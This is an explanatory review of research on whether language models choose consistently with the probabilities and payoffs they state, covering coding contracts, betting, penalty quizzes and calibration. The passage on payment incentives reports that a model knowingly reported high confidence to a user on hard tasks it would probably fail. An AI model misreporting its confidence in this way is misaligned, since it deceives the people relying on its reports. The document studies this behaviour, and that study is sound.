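# Do language model agents choose consistently with the probabilities and payoffs they state?

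## How to check a choice against a stated probability and payoff

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease or take on a piece of paid work. A model that runs as an agent makes some of these decisions itself. A user can ask the model how likely each outcome is, but an answer such as "60%" may not be the reason for what the model does next, even though the user would naturally assume it is. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the number could be text with no connection to any other output or decision. To find out, researchers collect both the stated numbers and the choices and check whether they are consistent.

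### The 60% bet

Take a model that gives some event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a case like this to ask whether such a model holds coherent beliefs in the first place. It certainly looks bad. The stated probability and the payoffs are all anyone needs to work out the bet's expected value, which is the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability:

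0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8

Declining pays nothing, so by its own number the model has passed up 0.8 points on average.

The same arithmetic shows how likely the event must be for the bet to be worth taking. Suppose the bet wins r points with probability p and otherwise loses 1. Accepting gains pr − (1 − p) points on average, which is above zero whenever p is greater than 1/(r + 1). This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. The threshold is one third for a bet that wins 2, so 60% is well above it, and 5% for a bet that wins 19. The same formula applies to avoiding harm. A doctor who considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a needless test should test anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 10%.

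All of this treats a point as a point, however many the chooser already has. Expected utility drops that assumption. It is the same weighted average, taken over how much the chooser values each outcome. Economists often use logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so that losing nearly everything is a disaster that no ordinary win makes up for. Now offer the 60% bet to an agent with logarithmic utility, and make the stake 99% of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 2.98 and a loss leaves it with a hundredth. The expected change in the logarithm of its wealth is

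0.6 × ln 2.98 + 0.4 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.655 − 1.842 ≈ −1.19

which is about as bad as losing 70% of its wealth for certain. The agent is right to refuse, even though the bet would raise its wealth by 79% on average. At this stake its threshold is about 81%, far above one third. (It would happily take the same bet at any stake below roughly three quarters of its wealth.)

A refusal on its own doesn't prove that a model ignores its stated probability, because nobody knows what a language model values. The model has no wealth against which to measure the points at stake. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value, could explain different behavior when a decision takes the form of a bet. This explanation seems strained for a one-point bet, but an experimenter who wants to exclude it has to do so in the design. Sun, Wang and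 colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this with a prompt that lists the penalty for each mistake and tells the model to choose the label with the lower expected penalty.

The other solution is to compare more than one choice. Suppose a model accepts a bet on events to which it gives 40% and refuses the identical bet on events to which it gives 60%. If the model prefers winning to losing, no attitude to risk can explain both choices. Yamin and colleagues build their tests on patterns like this one, so they don't need to assume any particular utility function.

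### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A complaint that some model "can't handle probabilities" might be about any of these:

- Is the stated probability accurate?
- Does the choice fit the stated probability?
- Does the choice fit odds that the prompt supplies?
- Does the choice stay the same when only the description changes?

A model can do well on one and badly on another, and the remedies differ.

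The accuracy of stated probabilities is mostly a matter of calibration. If a model gives 60% to a large number of events, about 60% of them should happen. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to succeed at programming tasks, and every model overestimated its chances. When offered paid contracts for such tasks, the models made decisions that roughly maximized expected utility given those inflated estimates. Their decisions were poor because the estimates were wrong, so teaching them to use their estimates better would have changed little.

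An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by stating an accurate belief and then not acting on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text, with a key to collect and a locked door. In three examples from the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, then moved into the wall anyway. Three examples don't establish how often this happens.

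Belief-action consistency is the agreement between a model's choices and its stated probabilities, given the payoffs. It differs from calibration, and a model can do better on one than on the other. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence without telling them what came next. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it or withdrew it. Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating separated committed answers from withdrawn ones, and right answers from wrong ones. Across four conversational models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the rating was clearly better at predicting whether the model would commit to its answer than whether the answer was right.

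This could happen simply because the model withdraws every answer below some confidence level. Its confidence would then predict the withdrawals very well, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that overlapped with the probability that the model's output layer assigned to the answer. The remainder still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. That makes it useful for forecasting what the model will do, but much less useful for deciding whether to trust the answer.

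When the right probability is known, it is possible to put a price on each kind of error. Sun and colleagues measure regret, the extra expected cost of a model's choice compared with the best choice available, and split it in two:

total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

Belief loss is the extra expected cost of doing what the stated probability recommends when that probability is wrong. The optimization residual is the expected cost of the model's actual choice minus that of the recommended choice. Total regret is the sum of the two. Suppose a false alarm costs 3 and a missed event costs 7, so the model should raise the alarm when the probability is above 30%. The true probability is 20%, but the model states 50%. The stated probability recommends raising the alarm, at an expected cost of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while staying quiet would cost 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The belief loss is therefore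 1.0. If the model raises the alarm, the residual is zero and its total regret is 1.0. If it stays quiet, the residual is −1.0 and its total regret is zero, because it made a better choice than the one its stated probability recommended. Negative residuals appear in the data, and they may mean that the model used one probability to decide and reported another.

On problems where models had to learn a probability from a table of past cases with three yes-or-no features, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning had a regret of 0.029, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible mistake. Only 0.007 of this came from wrong beliefs. The rest, called the residual, came from choices that didn't follow from the model's stated probabilities. With medium reasoning effort, total regret fell to 0.005 and the residual to zero. The smaller open model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, also without reasoning, was the most extreme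 case. Its stated probabilities were decent, but its choices largely failed to use them, and the residual made up 0.131 of its total regret of 0.149.

Putting the probability in the prompt makes it possible to test a model's choice without relying on its own estimate. In a follow-up experiment, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked it only to choose an action. It reliably chose the better action with medium reasoning, but did so 87.0% to 89.9% of the time without reasoning, depending on the condition. A good part of its difficulty therefore seems to be in using the probabilities to choose an action.

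Smolin and Wilder presented the same decisions in three ways: as a probability threshold to apply, as a pair of costs, and as a bet. An agent that maximizes expected value would choose the same way in all three. Choosing differently because the same outcomes and odds are described differently is called a framing effect. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when acting meant placing a bet, but this difference had mostly disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they plot.

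The four questions don't cover whether a model's probabilities agree with each other. A forecaster who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest sure profit that someone could make against models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Choices based on those forecasts might each fit the stated probability and still lose money as a set.

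Research of this kind began by stating the odds in the prompt and varying the wording. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between two gambles. Only the largest of the model's four sizes, Davinci, beat chance, and it did worse than people. They also repeated the problems from which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had developed prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases they tested for: it chose differently when the same problem was described in terms of losses instead of gains, preferred sure outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, and gave more weight to an increase in probability from 1% to 2% than to one from 41% to 42%. It also solved a famous logic puzzle but got it wrong when the cards were reordered. GPT-3 is now very old,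 so these results don't show how a current model will choose. On the simplest problems that Sun and colleagues set in 2026, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort had zero regret at all nine thresholds.

### Asking in one conversation or in two

An experimenter has to elicit both a probability or payoff and a choice from the model, and it matters a good deal whether the stated number is in the model's context when it chooses.

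Barkan and colleagues ask for the probability and the choice in one conversation. This resembles real use, where a person might ask for the odds and then for a recommendation, but stating the number can influence the choice that follows. Experiments on people have had this problem for decades, and economists say that asking for a belief can "contaminate" the action. Sun and colleagues measured the effect in the small open model Qwen3-8B by running the same problems with and without the stated probability in the conversation. When it stayed in the conversation, total regret went down and belief loss didn't change. The question about the probability was the same in both versions, so the improvement must have come from the step between number and choice, where the model made better use of a number it had just written.

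In a training experiment from the same work, the researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for stating an accurate probability and then, in the next turn, for choosing in line with it. On a task about issuing hail warnings, this training cut regret by 0.122 when the test had the same two-turn form, but by only 0.008 when the probability and the choice came from separate conversations. Nearly all of the gain depended on the model seeing its stated probability when it chose. High consistency within a single conversation is therefore weak evidence about how a model decides when nobody has asked it for a probability first.

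Yamin and colleagues use separate conversations for this reason. Unlike a person, a model can answer each question with no memory of the other. But models usually generate text with some randomness, so one that reasons before it answers may reach different conclusions in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each of three subject areas, they sampled five passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the passages.

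A model might state a probability of 60% in one conversation, then reason its way to 30% in the next and refuse the bet. The refusal would be consistent with the second estimate, since 30% is below the one-third threshold for accepting. The apparent gap between belief and action would come from a change in the model's estimate between conversations.

Asking the same question several times helps. Yamin and colleagues gave the model each of 200 cases per dataset five times, and Sun and colleagues averaged five reported probabilities, shuffling the order of the evidence each time. Smolin and Wilder also tried a compromise, in which the model reasons once and then gives its probability and its decisions in separate continuations of the same text. The probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when they shared their reasoning, sometimes much better. But the model wrote that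 reasoning in reply to a question about how likely the event was, so this design doesn't fully avoid the contamination either.

For now, asking a model for its probability is more practical than reading it from the model's internal activity. Okcu and colleagues train small classifiers, called probes, to do the latter for their maze. On maze states left out of the training, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% of the time afterwards. They did far better on coarser facts, such as whether the model held the key.

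### Why payment doesn't settle it

When economists want people to report probabilities honestly, they pay them according to a scoring rule. Sun and colleagues include a common one, the quadratic rule, in their prompt. A report of p scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects a score of 0.76 from reporting 60%, 0.67 from reporting 90% and 0.60 from reporting 100%. In general, someone who believes the chance is q gets the highest expected score by reporting q, and the expected score falls as the report moves away from q in either direction.

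A score is an incentive only for someone who wants it. With human subjects, researchers can assume that more money is better and pay them at the end. Yamin and colleagues think that any such assumption about a language model is hard to justify, and that a credible incentive is hard to create inside a simulation. The model has no use for the money, and usually none is paid.

Some evidence supports this worry. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models ranked outcomes coherently, but offering them the outcomes they preferred did not act as an incentive on writing tasks such as essays and translations. Explicit exhortation did change the quality of the work. A promise of payment can still affect answers. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to label people's occupations from texts that didn't contain the answer, so the valid response was that it could not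 tell. Adding one sentence that offered money for any other answer raised the share of unsupported labels from 17.0% to 29.3%. The offer probably worked as a hint about which answers were welcome, so an experimenter who adds a payment clause to get more honest numbers may instead get numbers that fit what the experimenter seems to want.

Payoffs can also give a model a reason to misreport its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gave a model its true chance of being right on each task and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, in a game with payoffs for both. Because the model had been told its true chance, a false report could not be an honest error. In the states of the game where theory predicts that the agent will always report high confidence, the model did so on about 72% of the hard tasks, which it knew it would probably get wrong.

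Most experimenters write the payoffs into the prompt as points, dollars or costs, and ask the model to act on them. Some instead infer what weights on the outcomes would explain the model's choices, which economists call revealed preference. Writing the payoffs down is simpler, but when a choice doesn't match the stated probability and payoffs, experimenters can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the model failed to use its probability or used it correctly with different payoffs.

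## Accepting or declining paid coding contracts

In a contract experiment published in December 2025, Barkan and colleagues gave models written payoffs and inferred the models' preferences from their choices. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The model plays a software contractor who is offered nine contracts, one at a time, each for a short Python program. For each, the model states how likely it is to solve the task in a single attempt, then accepts or declines. Correct code earns $1, incorrect code costs $1, and declining costs nothing. Earlier contracts stay in the conversation, along with the model's code, the outcomes and its running profit, so the model can learn from its record.

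### What a contract is worth

A contractor with probability p of success expects to earn 2p − 1 dollars by accepting. A risk-neutral contractor, who cares only about average profit, should therefore accept when p is above 50%.

From BigCodeBench's 1,140 programming problems, the researchers kept the 271 that every model solved and the 193 that every model failed. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after this selection, so for those two models the researchers replaced any task that didn't fit. Each run has nine positions, and each position can hold a solvable or an unsolvable task. The researchers ran all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns once, with randomly drawn tasks, so half of the contracts at each position are solvable, whatever came before. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, and neither does declining every contract. A contractor with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable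 half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered, or $4.50 per run.

If a model accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract offered is (a − b)/2 dollars. For example, a model that accepts 90% of the solvable tasks and 50% of the unsolvable ones earns an average of $0.20. A model that accepts nearly everything earns almost nothing, even if it consistently states higher probabilities for the tasks it can solve.

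### Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4.1

At the ninth contract, the average stated probability was still above 50% for every model, despite the failures recorded in their own conversations.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to decline contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half of those offered. Its profit had risen, although its stated probabilities had fallen only slightly. It had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, which the researchers measured as the chance that a solvable task gets a higher stated probability than an unsolvable one. It already had some ability to do this at the start, but could earn little from it while accepting most contracts.

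GPT-4.1 got slightly better at telling the tasks apart, but it kept accepting them at almost the same rate, its stated probabilities hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models improved their profits considerably with experience. General ability did not reliably predict which models would learn, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

### Working back from choices to a utility function

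Overconfidence explains why a model accepts too many contracts, but not why Sonnet 3.5 came to accept far fewer while still overconfident. To explain that drop, the researchers needed to know how high each model's stated probability had to be before it would accept a contract.

They grouped the decisions by the model's profit at the time, from −$8 to $8, because a risk-averse contractor might reasonably choose differently after winning or losing. Within each group, they found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions, which is the main evidence that the models' choices were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated.

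A threshold also reveals something about utility. At exactly the threshold probability p, accepting and declining should be equally good. If u(w) is the utility of having profit w, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so the researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and solved for the other values one at a time. Suppose a model's threshold is 80% at every level of profit. At zero profit, the equation is 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −4. At a profit of $1, it is 0.8 × u(2) = 1, which gives u(2) = 1.25. Starting from zero profit, losing a dollar therefore lowers utility four times as much as winning a dollar raises it, and winning a second dollar adds a quarter as much utility as winning the first.

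The fitted functions showed risk aversion for every model at every level of profit. The researchers measured it with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″(w)/u′(w), which is the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as profit rises. A constant 80% threshold corresponds to a coefficient of ln 4, or about 1.39 per dollar, while a risk-neutral contractor has a coefficient of zero. The paper plots the models' coefficients but does not list them. For most models, the coefficient was roughly constant down to a profit of −$2 and lower at larger losses. The researchers think this weakly resembles prospect theory, but the standard theory predicts that people who are behind will seek risk, which would put their threshold below 50%.

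High thresholds explain how a small change in confidence could produce a large change in behavior. A model with an 80% threshold might give half of its contracts a 95% chance of success and the other half 85%, and so accept them all. If it lowers every estimate by 10 points after some failures, to 85% and 75%, it accepts only half. Its average stated probability is still 80%, far above the true 50%. A risk-neutral contractor with the same estimates would have kept accepting every contract and earning nothing. Risk aversion therefore offset some of the models' overconfidence, but only in models that lowered their estimates enough to cross their thresholds.

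### Is "approximately rational" too generous?

Barkan and colleagues required a rational model to have a utility function that rises with profit, and every fitted function did. But this could hardly have turned out otherwise. Rearranging the equation above gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The fraction is positive for any threshold strictly between 0% and 100%. Since the researchers set the step from u(0) to u(1) at 1, every other step must be positive too. A single threshold at each level of profit separates acceptances from refusals, and this finding, unlike the positive steps, could have failed.

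A model that rarely declines contracts can easily satisfy even that condition. If a model accepted 95% of contracts at random, a threshold below all of its stated probabilities would classify 95% of its decisions correctly, even though the probabilities played no part in them. Sonnet 3.5 provides better evidence because it declined so many contracts.

The fitted utility function also obscures a conflict with the instructions. The prompt told the model to maximize profit, which makes 50% the right threshold for accepting. A model that states a 70% chance of success and declines gives up an expected 40 cents. This refusal would count as an error under the standard of Sun and colleagues, who fix the penalties in advance, but fitting a utility function afterwards reclassifies it as a preference.

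But the contract prompt also encouraged the model to decline. It told the model to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed" and described past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that declined a contract at 70% confidence may have been following this advice. Some of the measured risk aversion could therefore come from the prompt, and testing a version without the warnings would show how much.

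The models may have acted on lower probabilities than the ones they stated. Suppose a model has learned that it solves only half of the tasks to which it gives 80%. To maximize expected profit, it should decline any task to which it gives less than 80%. The fitting procedure would label this model strongly risk-averse, although it was risk-neutral and had only corrected for an inflated estimate. Sonnet 3.5 fits this description quite well, because experience changed its decisions much more than it changed its stated probabilities. However, most models showed less risk aversion once they had lost more than $2, when their losses gave the most reason to doubt their stated probabilities. Comparing thresholds at the same profit after different numbers of failures would help separate risk aversion from corrected estimates, since a utility function that depends only on profit predicts no difference.

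If the models were correcting their estimates, they would act on probabilities different from the ones they state, but the stated probabilities would still predict which contracts they accept.

### Did asking for the number create the agreement?

The model had to write its likelihood of success and then its decision in one line, so the stated likelihood could easily have influenced the decision.

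The researchers acknowledge that a self-reported probability may differ from whatever guides the model's decisions. They respond that the reports strongly predict the decisions and that the decisions are approximately rational given the reports. This is evidence that the reports aren't meaningless, but it doesn't show that the same probability would have guided the decision if the model hadn't been asked to state it.

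*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to their view with an experiment that measured confidence separately. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, all of them old by now. Each model first answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions with no option to decline. The researchers recorded the probability that the model's output layer gave to its answer and, in a separate pass, asked the model to rate its confidence. They then asked the questions again with an option to decline. Each measure helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after accounting for the other.

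Confidence and decisions were less closely related than in the contract experiment. For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in confidence, measured from the output layer, made declining about 12 points less likely, so its choices shifted gradually around a threshold of about 77%. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contract results are probably neater partly because the number and the decision were side by side.

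Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's internal activity while it was answering, by adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguished its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that something like confidence affects the choice. However, the researchers picked the high- and low-confidence examples partly by how much probability the model gave to declining, so the pattern may include a tendency to decline as well as a lack of confidence.

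However, Sun and colleagues cite 2025 work by Pal and colleagues in which even well-calibrated confidence did not always lead to actions consistent with it.

### The missing test with reasoning

Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the models capable of it, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then report how likely it was to solve it. The experiment therefore tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in a mode that people often don't use for programming.

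In response, the researchers ran a separate experiment on 499 larger software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-Bench Verified. A model can't complete these repairs by reasoning alone. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times and estimated its chance of success after every use. The four reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on, were no better at predicting their success than the models without reasoning, and sometimes worse. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

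This suggests that reasoning wouldn't have fixed the overconfidence. We don't know whether reasoning would have changed the decisions, because nobody offered these models contracts to accept or decline. The researchers suggest running the contract experiment on multi-step tasks. That would be well worth doing, because reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-5.5's errors in turning probabilities into choices in the work by Sun and colleagues.

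### Later models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the accept-or-decline experiment on later models. But several 2026 papers repeat the part about confidence and show that overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the tasks are.

Models are also overconfident on difficult software repairs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability that other copies of themselves had succeeded at each of 100 tasks, after the attempts were finished. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Before any work had begun, Gemini's average estimate was 99%. In November 2026, *EmbodiedMonitor* reported that eight recent models generally predicted near-complete success before starting embodied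 tasks, in which a model acts through a body such as a robot.

On easier repairs, some models instead underestimate their chance of success. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to forecast their success on 93 tasks, of which each model solved between 75% and 81%. GPT-5.2's average forecast was 63%, but it solved 81%. Gemini 3 Pro also solved 81%, but its average forecast was 93%. The forecasts of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were within about four points of their actual success rates.

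The researchers then simulated an auction in which a failed job cost $2. A formula set each model's bid at the payment that would just cover its expected costs:

bid = [running cost + 2 × (1 − p)]/p

Ignoring running costs, a model that states a 93% probability of success should bid about $0.15, and one that states 63% should bid about $1.17. The simulated buyer would pay at most $1, so an underconfident model could bid too high to win work it was capable of doing. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and earned less than a cent per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini, which was overconfident, won 84.6% and made the largest profit of the six models, at 30.3 cents per task. It would have done far worse on Barkan and colleagues' contracts, where half of the tasks were too hard for every model.

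Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. Forecasts became more accurate, but average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents. Sonnet 3.5 had profited from its record by becoming more selective, while its stated probabilities barely changed. A formula that computes bids from the stated probability can't reproduce that selectivity.

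## Bets on open questions and penalties for wrong answers

In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model write its chance of success and its decision in one line, and the two mostly agreed. Models' decisions agreed much less with their stated probabilities in two other experiments. In one, models bet on real forecasting questions. In the other, they could leave a question blank instead of risking a penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from a tenth of a point to 100 points.

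### Betting against a market price

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) collected 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They asked each model to write its probability as a number. As a second measure, they asked for a one-letter answer, "T" or "F", and recorded the probability that the model's output layer gave to "T". Another prompt then showed the model the market's probability and gave it $100 to bet with.

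The market's probability works as a price. If the market's probability of Yes is 45.4%, a ticket that pays a dollar on Yes costs 45.4 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar on No costs 54.6 cents. A model that puts the chance of Yes at 60% should buy Yes, because its estimate implies an expected gain of 14.6 cents per ticket. A model that puts the chance at 30% should buy No, because its estimate makes that ticket worth 70 cents. Pal and colleagues count a bet as directionally consistent if it is on the side that the model's own probability makes profitable. This can be the side the model rates as less likely. If the model's probability of Yes is 30% and the market's is 20%, the consistent bet is Yes.

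How much to bet depends on the utility function, which the prompt specifies. To maximize expected money, the model should put all $100 on the profitable side. With logarithmic utility, it should follow the Kelly criterion. For a model that believes the chance is q when the market says m, and q is the larger, the right share of its money to put on Yes is

(q − m)/(1 − m)

At 60% against 45.4%, this is 0.146/0.546, or about $27 of the $100.

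No model bet on the side consistent with its probabilities more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the two GPT models bet on the inconsistent side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were also further from the amounts their probabilities implied than a bet of zero would have been.

GPT-4o could place such bets correctly. When asked to bet on whether a fair coin would land heads, with the market's probability wrongly set at 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount on the right side under both utility functions. Gemma bet on the wrong side in two of the four cases, so its results on the real questions are weak evidence of whether it acts on its beliefs.

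A better explanation for GPT-4o may be that its estimate changed between the two prompts. The betting prompt shows the market's figure and then asks the model to "form your own estimate of the true probability" before it bets. Moving partway toward the market's figure wouldn't make the model switch sides. For example, averaging an earlier estimate of 30% with the market's 45.4% gives about 38%, which still favors No. To favor Yes, the new estimate would have to be above 45.4%, which is more likely if the model estimates the probability from scratch.

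Each model also tended to choose the same side under the two utility functions, with a correlation of around 85% to 90%, so the bets weren't random and something other than the earlier probability was influencing them. The wording of the prompt may have been one influence. The sample prompt for the real questions contains a single worked example, a bet on Yes, whereas the coin prompt has one for each side. The description of the market could also have affected the bets. Pal and colleagues write that they told models the market was fair, but they call it inefficient in their sample prompt. A model that believed the price was fair would expect no profit from either side.

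Asking the model to state its probability after it sees the price, just before it bets, would help show whether it changed its estimate or ignored it. Pal and colleagues suggest a similar step as a remedy, in which the model expresses its belief before it acts.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Three models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer math and logic questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and bets under 1,000 coins about 74% of the time. The models evidently bet more when they had better reason to. But this result compares bet size with accuracy, and a correct bet can still contradict a probability the model gave elsewhere.

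### How the same models revise a probability

A model's estimate can jump when it sees a market price. Pal and colleagues tested how well a model handles new information more generally, using records of 767 patients. The model saw some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and gave a probability of diabetes. It then saw the remaining measurements and gave a second probability.

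Bayes' rule determines what the second probability should be. Let p be the first probability, a the chance of seeing the new measurements in a patient with diabetes, and b the chance of seeing them in a patient without it. Then

new probability = pa/[pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose the model starts at p = 30% and gives 70% for a and 30% for b. Its new probability should be 0.21/(0.21 + 0.21), or 50%. If it moves to 75% instead, it has overreacted by 25 points, and the squared error is 0.25², or about 0.06. Because the researchers got p, a and b from the model itself, such an error means that the model's own numbers conflict, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

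Llama had the lowest average squared error, at 0.06. The other six models were between 0.11 and 0.25, and a model that missed by 50 percentage points every time would get 0.25. For every model except GPT-4o, seeing the rest of the patient's record also made the second probability a less accurate forecast of the diagnosis than the first.

These numbers may exaggerate how badly the models reason. The models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so the researchers instead used the output layer's probability of printing "T". If a model always prints "T" once diabetes seems more likely than not, that probability could jump from near 0% to near 100% after a small change in the model's estimate of the patient's risk.

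Pal and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. The new version drops the Bayesian test, adds an experiment on tool use, and keeps the betting results, including the 79% ceiling.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

A quiz with penalties avoids the market price altogether. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a point for a correct answer, took away λ points for a wrong one, and gave nothing for "ABSTAIN". A model with confidence c expects c − λ(1 − c) points from answering. This is above zero when

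c > λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is about 9%, so even a guess that is probably wrong can be worth making. The threshold rises to 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected gain of 0.78 points if the penalty is 0.1 and an expected loss of 19.2 points if it is 100.

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set written by experts; GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On all three, models almost never left a question blank, and the share they left blank barely changed between a penalty of 0.1 and a penalty of 100. Their stated confidence barely changed either. On GPQA with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 68%, far below the 91% it needed to justify answering. Its decisions agreed with the threshold on 0.5% of the questions,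 so it answered nearly every question it should have left blank.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. The table gives the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. At a penalty of 10, a score of −0.5 is a loss of 5.5 points per question.

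| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the threshold | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
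| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Applying the threshold would have raised every model's score by a lot, but every score in the table is below zero, which a model would have scored by leaving the whole exam blank. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its confidence was low enough for the program to leave nearly everything blank. The gains are good evidence that models ignored the penalty, but much weaker evidence that they could have used their stated confidence to choose which hard questions to answer.

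The remaining losses in the last column come from overconfidence. Qwen's average confidence was 94% on an exam where it got most answers wrong, so the program let it answer many questions it should have skipped. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. Large penalties therefore lower scores most on difficult tests, where stated confidence is least reliable. On the easy GSM8K problems, applying the threshold changed every model's score by less than 0.02, even at the high penalties.

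A taste for risk is a poor explanation for these choices. If GPT-5-nano is 51% sure and a wrong answer loses 100 points, answering makes sense only if losing 100 points is about as bad as gaining one point is good. The wording of the prompt is a more plausible explanation. After the scoring rules, it included the instruction to "provide your best answer", which a model could easily take to mean that it had to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried telling the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer. Neither version gave the confidence threshold for answering, so the model had to work it out from the penalty.

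### Why confidence can predict a choice and still miss the threshold

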